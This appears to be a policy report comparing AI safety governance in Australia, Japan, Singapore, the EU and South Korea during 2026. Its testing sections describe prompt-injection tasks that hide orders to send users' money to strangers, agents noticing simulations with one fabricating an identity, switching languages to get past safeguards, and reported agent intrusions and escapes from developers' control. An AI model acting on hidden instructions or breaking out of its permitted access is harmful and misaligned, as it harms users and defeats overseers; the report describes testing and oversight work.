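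### The committee's final report

The committee's report was due on 30 November, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* shows that it was out by the 24th. It makes 46 recommendations, including more money for the institute. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) gives the most useful details, which are about evaluators and incident reports.

Committee members want evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. A company that trains its models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Since companies train most frontier models outside Australia, this would probably be the usual route, and much of the evidence would come from American or British testers. The White House showed in September 2026 that it might object to British testers seeing American models early,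 and an Australian law that relied on the network would face the same risk.

The committee recommends that regulators should not be able to penalise a company based on information it had to report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate for themselves and impose penalties based on what they found. This seems sensible, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to look less hard for incidents. But it could also help a careless company that reports everything quickly, because the regulator would have to rebuild the same case independently.

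The committee also asks the government to consider how general chatbots that give legal, financial or mental health advice fit with the regulated professions. That might settle who should act when a general chatbot gives a child bad health advice.

None of these recommendations binds the government. More details about the standards were expected by the end of 2026, and ministers had apparently not released them by early December.

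### Who influenced the government

Three questions help to judge who influenced each decision: who asked for the measure first, what reason ministers gave for it, and what had changed just before. Each answer can mislead, since, for example, ministers often ignore the first people to ask and can think of a reason after they have decided.

The tests mostly give the same result for the decision to drop the guardrails. The Productivity Commission had asked ministers to pause work on the law, ministers gave much the same reason (existing laws should come first), and a new minister had recently taken over. Technology companies probably contributed, but the government was not simply doing what they asked, since it refused a copyright exception. Public opinion had no visible effect. Husic had cited it as the reason for proposing guardrails, and it had not obviously turned against them when his colleagues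 dropped them.

The strongest evidence of safety campaigners' influence is the institute, which they had requested for two years. Foreign partners may have mattered as much, since Australia had belonged to the international network for a year without its own institute.

The July turn is harder to explain. The ACTU had asked for mandatory data centre rules and a coordinating office. It got the office straight away and a promise of the rules. Artists had asked for control over their work. Albanese's stated reasons, especially bargaining power and public acceptance, fit the unions' case fairly well, though any government might say the same about a wave of foreign construction. His warning about dependence also fits an event in June that he did not mention in the speech, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models for customers everywhere.

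The Medicare breach had happened by July, but OpenAI did not tell the government about it until September, so the breach cannot explain what happened in July. The parliamentary committee and Charlton's hint about new powers also came before the disclosure.

The breach is the best explanation for the safety duties added in November. Albanese presented the regulator as a response to it, the committee cited it in its letter, and the duty to report incidents addresses what went wrong. The breach followed a series of other intrusions by OpenAI's models, as Mayger notes. In October, researchers also used AI to find weaknesses that forced several government websites offline for urgent repairs.

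The breach probably changed the plan less than the headlines suggested. Ministers had already promised a bill for 2027 and were considering stronger enforcement, so the breach gave them a reason to add frontier safety to that bill. The 2024 guardrails had also set a precedent for independent assessment. Without the breach, Australia might still have had a frontier regulator, but perhaps later and with a weaker reporting duty.

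Albanese also pointed to the American midterm elections of 3 November. He said the results reflected his July argument that companies without a social licence would lack community support. The elections came a week before the announcement, too late to shape most of the plan, though they may have reassured him that it was popular.

### What each group asked for and did not get

| Group | What it wanted | Where things stood in early December 2026 |
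| --- | --- | --- |
| Unions | An AI act, an authority and enforceable workplace agreements | A promised law and regulator for frontier companies, but no workplace agreements |
| Technology companies | A copyright exception and certainty for investors | No exception, and copyright rules still unsettled |
| Data centre operators | Rules that would not deter investment | A promise of faster approvals, along with new costs for power and water |
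| Productivity Commission | New AI rules only as a last resort | Government policy until July 2026 |
| Creative workers | Control over their work and payment for its use | A promise of both, but no payment scheme |
| Safety campaigners | A well-led institute with a clear mission | An institute with a broad job and a small budget |
| Australian Computer Society | Set standards for the people who test models | No announced standards |
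| Australian Academy of Science | A national computing plan and a levy to pay for it | No levy, and support in principle from the committee |

The Australian Academy of Science wanted to charge AI companies, large cloud providers and data centre operators 2.5% of their revenue and spend the money on public computing infrastructure. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the academy welcomes the committee's idea of reserving some private capacity for public use but calls it insufficient.

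Copyright could set artists and safety officials against each other. The government wants companies to train models in Australia partly because it expects this to give the authorities more access and influence. The committee would require companies that train there to give security agencies early access to their models. But companies see the current copyright arrangements as an obstacle to training in Australia, so any concession to artists could weaken the agencies' best chance of seeing a model early.

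The committee tried to satisfy both sides by recommending a payment mechanism and commercial deals, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. It did not expressly recommend that companies ask permission before training. Senator Pocock dissented, arguing that companies should have to ask, and that Parliament should not change copyright law for three years while the authorities enforce existing protections.

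Unions have the most left to win. The 2024 guardrails would probably have covered software that employers use to hire or dismiss people. The November duties apply only to companies that develop frontier models, so they would place no new obligations on an employer that buys such software. The committee made recommendations on workplace monitoring and consultation with workers, and the government has listed AI at work among its safety priorities. But neither gives workers a right they can enforce against an employer.

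## Japan and Singapore: guidance, testing tools and joint exercises

Japan's and Singapore's AI safety institutes put much of their effort into helping companies test the AI products they build or buy. Early access to frontier models, which the British institute depends on, matters less for this work. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, mainly wants to know whether it gives doctors the right dose, and can test that on the finished product. Both countries offer companies free guides and software, but neither institute can require companies to use them. Singapore also helped lead the international network's first three joint tests, including one on AI agents in nine languages.

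### A small office shared among Japan's ministries

The Japanese institute's secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It takes policy direction from the Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies, including those for defence, policing, and health and labour. Five research and technical organisations are formal partners. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" and acknowledges that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. The organisations involved also have different rules on handling information.

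Japan's institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. It estimated that its British counterpart had about 200, and the American centre and the EU AI Office about 60 each. In December 2025 the Japanese cabinet approved a plan to double the institute's staff immediately. Three months later the institute still found hiring difficult, because AI specialists are scarce and civil service rules restrict what it can offer them. Its status report does not include a budget.

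Japan's institute defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. A Japanese company that wants to use AI to screen job applicants can consult the institute's guidance on fairness, whereas British ministers removed bias from the remit of the UK's institute.

That guidance consists mainly of two documents. The first sets out ten criteria for evaluating systems built on language models, such as whether the system stays stable when given garbled or hostile input, and whether the company has managed its data properly (Japan AISI (2026)). The second, Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), explains how developers and providers can attack their own systems to see whether the safeguards work. In March 2025 the institute added a worked example. It attacked a system that looks up documents before answering, and it wrote up the results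 as a company would.

Companies still had to turn the guides into specific test questions and data, which took expertise and a lot of trial and error. The institute thought this was holding companies back, so in September 2025 it released an open-source tool that included the tests and data. About ten companies then joined a task force to report where the tool did not fit their business, and the institute planned changes for the fiscal year that began in April 2026. More than 30 organisations joined a separate working group to try out safety evaluation in areas such as robotics and healthcare.

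These numbers reflect interest among Japanese companies, but they measure participation and not how many products were tested. Technical standards may eventually make the guidance more influential, because a customer can write a standard into a contract more easily than a general guide. The institute's staff help draft Japanese and international standards for managing AI and checking that systems conform.

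The institute has done less on frontier models. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. In March 2026 it still listed evaluating frontier models for misuse as future work and wrote that Japan needed to explore the kind of cooperation with companies that Britain and the United States already had.

### Japan's AI act

Japan's AI promotion act took full effect on 1 September 2025. It sets out national policy on AI and contains no fines. The main guidance for companies is still the government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which the institute helps the economy ministry update.

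The act requires a national AI plan, which calls for the institute to double its staff and evaluate AI models. The institute also expects to give technical support to government investigations under Article 16 of the act into problems such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. An investigation could embarrass a company even without a fine, but it would usually start after something had gone wrong, and the act gives the institute no power to demand an unreleased model.

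### Singapore's university institute

According to Singapore AISI, the country's designated AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. It works in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body for the digital economy. IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre. Weatherall puts the institute's budget at about A$11 million a year.

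Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the AI institute at another Singaporean university, says IMDA brings the researchers practical problems from companies. His account is favourable, which is unsurprising because it comes from an article on IMDA's own website, *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026).

Companies can use two free government-backed tools. AI Verify is a framework and toolkit for checking an AI system's fairness, robustness, safety and transparency. Project Moonshot, which the authority developed for language models, combines standard tests with automated attacks.

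Much of Singapore's research concerns language and culture. Lam Kwok Yan, who runs the Digital Trust Centre, gives the example of asking a model to criticise the monarchy, which is normal in one country and offensive in another. Kankanhalli adds that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by switching languages mid-prompt. A developer that tests only in English would miss this weakness.

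### The joint exercise on AI agents

The international network runs joint exercises partly to learn how much test results depend on the method used. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that small differences in method could have a large effect on the results. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, on testing in different languages, in February 2025. The third, on AI agents, is the latest the network is known to have published. It first appeared in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

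Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part in the joint exercise. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the exercise used some software from the American centre. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks.

For the fraud and leak tests, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks of three kinds in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 2,808 runs. Singapore ran them on Moonshot with simulated tools, so that no agent could send a real email or move real money. Most tasks came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud.

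| Kind of task | Example | How the agent passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | Find a fake passport | It refuses outright |
| Ordinary request with a hidden instruction | Read a file that contains an order to send the user's money to a stranger | It does not act on the hidden order, and does not refuse the ordinary request |
| Ordinary request that is unclear or risky | Post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | It leaves the password out or asks the user first |

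People fluent in each language read the record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and marked the run as a pass, a fail or impossible to assess. Two other models graded the same runs, and the organisers kept the models' grades on a separate sheet so they would not influence the human graders. The organisers did not name any of the four models.

| Model | Role | Result, depending on language |
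| --- | --- | --- |
| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Passed 33–57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| B (smaller, open-weight) | Agent | Passed 14–35% of tasks, 23% on average |
| C (large, closed) | Grader | Disagreed with people on 15–36% of runs |
| D (smaller, open-weight) | Grader | Disagreed with people on 23–41% of runs |

The agents' scores mix unsafe behaviour with incompetence, so they are less alarming than they look. The best scores in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99%. In this one, an agent failed if it did something harmful, but also if it refused an innocent job or, in some cases, couldn't do it. Failures on innocent tasks were common (about 30% of those in English). By the published formula, a run that nobody could assess also lowered the pass rate. Model B's score therefore doesn't mean that it did something harmful in 77% of its runs.

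The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. With 156 tasks, a score such as Model A's average has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Model A's nine scores were spread over 24 points, while chance alone would typically spread such scores over about 12. Something besides chance probably contributed, but it may not have been a difference in the model's safety. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, which could make the tool fail. Some graders were also quicker than others to call a run impossible to assess. English had the highest overall pass rate, at about 40%, but its advantage held for Model A and not for Model B.

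The automated graders did worse than their percentages suggest. People passed about 35% of all the runs, so a grader that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, or slightly more if the runs that nobody could assess are excluded. Model C did much better than that in its best language, but neither model did clearly better in its worst languages. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

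The automated graders were also mostly too lenient, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test. When a task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the graders classified the request as harmless. In another case, a grader noted that the agent had started a task but still recorded an outright refusal. The human graders were an imperfect standard too, because they found some tasks hard to classify, such as one that depended on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

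Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, at least twice for Model A and five times for Model B in English. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, then advised the user to run such simulations "responsibly and ethically". A year later, the inquiry into Mythos 5 found a more serious version of the same problem.

For the cyber tests, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models on 119 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the success rate more than anything else. Rewording the instructions or taking away a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit to 5 million barely helped, even though one model had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder set. The token result is already out of date, because Mythos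 Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens in April 2026.

On about half of the challenges in the easier set, the two models also succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The fraud and leak tests gave each agent only one attempt per task, so they provide little evidence of how it would do on the same task again.

The network's first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July 2026. The AI Security Institute says the guide is meant for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and keep records. The members plan to turn to agents next. Singapore's institute has separately published advice on testing a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

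### Pairing companies with testers

Singapore has tried this kind of testing on real products. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each product had to be in use or close to launch, and its tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or ran it. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 12 of the 17 products were for internal users and that most had a person checking the output.

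Another system tested was AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers. The firm PRISM Eval used automated attacks to map how the chatbot responded in six areas, and a second firm, Guardrails AI, simulated users' questions (AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025)).

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that confidentiality rules sometimes limited what testers could see, including a product's built-in instructions and even the product itself.

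A few hundred test cases are enough to find common faults but too few to rule out rare ones. If a chatbot answers 300 realistic questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. That rate would probably be acceptable at an airport, but it would be far too high for the chatbot that Changi General Hospital later had tested, which gives junior doctors guidance on medication doses.

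The two most common ways to grade the answers were human review and using another model. The foundation recommends checking model graders against human ones, and the joint exercise gives a good reason to do this separately for each language.

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, replaced the pilot in July 2025. Testing takes up to three months and ends in a case study. The government does not run the tests, and taking part brings no regulatory approval. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 products from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). One was a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and young people.

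### Whether the testing changes products

The evidence that the tests find faults is stronger than the evidence that companies fix them. Testing with Moonshot showed that an AI mathematics tutor answered questions about science, which it was not supposed to do. IMDA describes the fault but does not say what the developers did about it. The pilot's summary gives the number of products, testers and risks, but not the number of repairs.

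Resaro, a testing firm, says its work on several products, some connected with the pilot, identified specific improvements they needed before they were ready for use, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. This is plausible, since a company that has spent weeks on a test has a reason to use the results. But Resaro sells these tests, and identifying improvements does not show that the companies made them.

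A company with a good product has reason to take part because it gets publicity, introductions to testers and, in some cases, money towards the cost. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, gave a broader reason in *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, arguing that "trust is a business risk" because hesitant customers make a company less competitive.

A company that expects poor results has much less reason to volunteer, since it faces no penalty for staying away and would have to produce a case study if it joined. Anonymity can help, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2025) identifies some participants only by descriptions such as "Multinational Insurer". An anonymous company can learn from a bad result without embarrassment, but it gives up the publicity.

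The products in these programmes are probably better than average. Lee Gang, who runs the AI provider ELGO AI, told IMDA that most providers "just develop and launch" and that perhaps one in ten asks how to evaluate a product properly. His figure is only an impression, but if it is roughly right, free tools mostly reach companies that were already worried.

### What industry and unions asked for

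At the end of the pilot, participants asked for industry standards, accreditation for testers, more automated testing and more sharing of good practice. IMDA responded with a draft testing toolkit. Its voluntary guidelines cover four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. In May 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced an accreditation programme for testers.

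The AI Verify Foundation named six organisations interested in accreditation, all of which had already tested products in the pilot or the sandbox. They would gain from an official mark that newer competitors lack. Buyers could gain too, because a hospital or an airport has no easy way to tell a competent tester from a poor one.

Japanese companies have influenced Japan's institute mainly through its working groups. Eleven IT industry associations have joined its meetings on AI security. Its staff have also spoken at events, including those of Keidanren, the main business federation.

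Union influence is much harder to document. The Japanese institute's status report lists several industry bodies and no union. Unions may still have conveyed their views through the labour ministry, which helps oversee the institute. In Singapore, the published requests came from the pilot's participants, who were all testers or organisations using AI. Workers had a direct interest in some of the results because the products included software for screening job candidates.

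## European Union and South Korea: what changes when a law arrives

The EU AI Office and South Korea's AI safety institute both started in 2024 with no power to make a developer hand over a model. Each now works under a binding law, but only the AI Office gained powers from it. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to models, and the European Commission, of which it is part, can fine developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act gave the institute a legal basis in January 2026 but gave the powers to the science ministry, which promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

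### How the AI Office got its powers

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* cites. The office is not a separate agency, and any reference to it in the AI Act legally means the Commission.

The Act's first duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the Commission's working definition as a model trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language. Providers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

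The Act presumes that any model above its 10^25 threshold has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

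For the first year, the duties were law but the office could not enforce them. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel can have done little before the year ended.

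### Who shaped the code of practice

The code of practice sets out procedures for meeting the Act's short, general duties. Companies can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and prove its compliance some other way.

Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They started on 30 September 2024 and consulted about 1,000 interested parties, with four rounds planned by April 2025, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The final text came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models.

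Developers had their own workshops with the drafters. Two groups that track lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. By then, the third draft had made assessing several risks optional, including some to fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It gives developers more discretion over other risks.

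Safety campaigners did better on outside testing. The code requires independent evaluators for the most advanced models, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described external testing as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her description goes a little further than the Act, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing but lets developers do both internally. A developer that hasn't signed the code could dispute her reading.

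OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Organisations of authors, performers and publishers thought the copyright rules did too little for them.

Unions had more at stake in the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover software for hiring and managing workers. Employers will have to tell staff and their representatives before they use such a system at work. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both these rules and the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission kept the model duties on schedule but in November proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The amended Act gave companies much of the delay they wanted.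 It moved most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Workers will therefore wait 16 months longer for these protections.

### From a question to a fine

The office normally begins by requesting information under Article 91. It can ask for a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

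If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model. It can also do so when the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A draft of the detailed rules also listed the model's weights, internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. British testers have to negotiate for such access.

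The third step is to require changes. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments. Only a request to reduce a risk expressly requires an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article's wording would therefore allow the Commission to restrict a model its experts had never tested, if this was "necessary and appropriate", but the Commission would probably find such a decision hard to defend in court.

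Under *Article 101* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer can face a fine for breaking its duties, withholding information, refusing access or ignoring a required measure.

Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam expects more orders to correct faults than large fines in the first year. He said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine. This is plausible for developers that earn money from a model every day.

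The AI Office both examines models and helps to punish their developers. A British parliamentary committee wants to keep these two jobs apart, and Australia plans to separate them. The office's powers also depend on a model being on the EU market, so it is unclear whether they cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations.

### What the office has done with them

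The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as the 29th, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. The 24th is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers and the 29th was a Saturday.

One set of questions went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

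The office then turned to the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about these before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. She says she could not confirm this independently. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

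On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that developers did not always know what their agents were doing, which is supported by OpenAI's delay in noticing its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal.

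The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after getting its powers, the office had publicly used only its power to request information.

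A formal case would test an unclear part of the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Euronews dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. That duty would mean little if it began only at release. The sources who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

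The companies might also object that some of the hacks happened before 2 August 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Enforcement is politically difficult too, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

### South Korea gives the powers to a ministry

South Korea opened its institute on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said the new institute was not a regulator and would help Korean AI companies deal with risks that might hold them back. The new institute planned to have about 30 staff.

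The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, 29 days after the AI safety institute opened, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 lets the science minister run an AI safety institute. Its tasks include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, cooperating with other countries, and supporting the safety measures that the Act requires of companies. This legal basis makes the institute harder to abolish quietly, but it does not let the institute require anyone to hand over a model.

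The duties on companies resemble the European ones but apply to fewer models. They cover systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. Separate rules cover "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices and hiring, and the labelling of AI-generated content.

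If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect the company and order it to stop or correct the violation. The Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for only three offences: failing to tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea when a foreign company is required to, and disobeying a ministry order. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore cannot be fined unless it also disobeys an order. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, although the order and the publicity might matter to it.

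The ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year and would hold back inspections during this time except in serious cases, such as deaths or grave violations of rights. Companies had asked for more time, and in 2025 a member of the National Assembly proposed delaying the duties by three years. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry organisation, only 2% had a plan for complying. That is a fair argument for patience with small companies, but the grace period also covers the largest foreign developers, which have lawyers to handle compliance.

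Human rights groups wanted a stricter law. The day after it took effect, the lawyers' association Minbyun and three other organisations objected that it did little to protect people harmed by AI. They wanted more protection for people affected by AI decisions, such as job applicants and patients, but the Act mostly defines "users" as the businesses that use the system. The ministry kept the grace period. Unions had less visible influence on it than the start-ups did.

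### Before and after, on four points

The two laws differ most clearly in how testers get access to models. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Since August, a developer with a model on the European market has risked a fine if it refuses a formal demand for access. Nothing comparable changed for the Korean institute, which still needs a company to agree or the ministry to use its own powers.

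The AI Office's staff grew before its powers took effect. An encyclopedia entry, *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, lists 60 employees for 2024. By mid-2026 Virkkunen put the number at more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Just over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, and not all of them had technical backgrounds. The British institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

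The office can also call on its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and the panel's 60 members, who include Yoshua Bengio. Most panel members have full-time jobs elsewhere, so they can check a difficult judgement more easily than supervise a developer every day.

Neither law has made test results much more public. The office has published guidelines, the code and a template for the training summaries. According to the European Commission, developers now send the office safety frameworks, reports on their models and incident reports through a confidential platform. The office is not known to have published a test of a named model. Someone who wants to know how well GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network still has to read the British institute's reports. A regulator has reasons to be cautious, since a premature accusation could damage a company and weaken the case against it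 in court.

| | AI Office before August 2026 | AI Office since | Korean institute before January 2026 | Korean institute since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to models | Only if the developer offered it | Can demand it for models on the EU market | By agreement | By agreement, or through the ministry |
| Staff and skill | From 60 to more than 140 | The same core, plus 60 outside experts | About 30 planned | No staff level set in law |
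| What it publishes | Guidelines and the code | Little about individual companies | Research and joint tests with other institutes | No duty to publish test results |
| After a bad result | Talks with the developer | Required changes, restriction or a fine | Advice | Advice, with orders left to the ministry |

The last row matters most to a developer. Nobody in Europe has paid a fine yet, but a company that gives the office a poor answer could now face a restriction in a large market, whereas before August it faced another meeting. In Korea, a bad result from the institute leads to a penalty only if the ministry agrees, orders a correction and then finds that the company disobeyed.

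### Did the voluntary period prepare the law?

Legislators in the EU and South Korea had mostly finished their AI laws before the new testing bodies could teach them much about testing. EU negotiators settled the AI Act's main terms in December 2023, a month before the Commission created the office. Korea's institute had existed for four weeks when the National Assembly passed the Basic Act. These dates give little support to a common argument for starting with voluntary arrangements, which is that governments learn from them how to write a good law.

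The time before enforcement was more useful for working out details. Enforcing the European duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks required deciding what a good assessment contained, and the code set out a first version. The office also hired staff, wrote its procedures and was ready to send formal questions three weeks after its powers began. Korea had a year to write the decree that set its computing-power threshold.

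But this kind of preparation did not reveal the law's most awkward gap, its unclear treatment of models that are being tested. The AI Act was written mostly with models sold to the public in mind, and the 2026 hacks came from models under test. If Europe had waited until after the hacks to legislate, it might have written a clearer rule on testing, but it would have had no binding duties to enforce when they happened.

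### Did it let companies postpone the law?

The opposite complaint is that voluntary periods let companies put off binding rules. Europe's year without enforcement provides decent evidence for this. Bertuzzi (2026) reports that in March 2026 an official said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, even the training summary the law already required. By August more than 30 companies still had not published a detailed summary.

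Mätzler remembers the office's approach that year as very cooperative. He was describing the supervisor and the official was describing the companies, so both may be right. A friendly supervisor with no power to fine gives a company short of time a good reason to deal with other rules first.

Yet the largest developers could not postpone the enforcement date, which the Act had fixed in advance as 2 August 2026. European companies succeeded in delaying the high-risk rules but not the duties on models, probably in part because the code existed and the high-risk standards did not. This gives companies that help write standards an uncomfortable incentive to work slowly, because a late standard can become an argument for delaying the law.

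Campaigners now worry that regulators will accept what companies tell them even when the law applies. In November 2026 The Future Society, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to use every step of the Act, including market removal and fines. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves. The office could check these claims through an evaluation under Article 92, which it can start without anyone's permission.

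Korean companies can more easily seek a longer grace period. The National Assembly did not write the period into the Basic Act, so the ministry can extend it beyond January 2027 without a vote.
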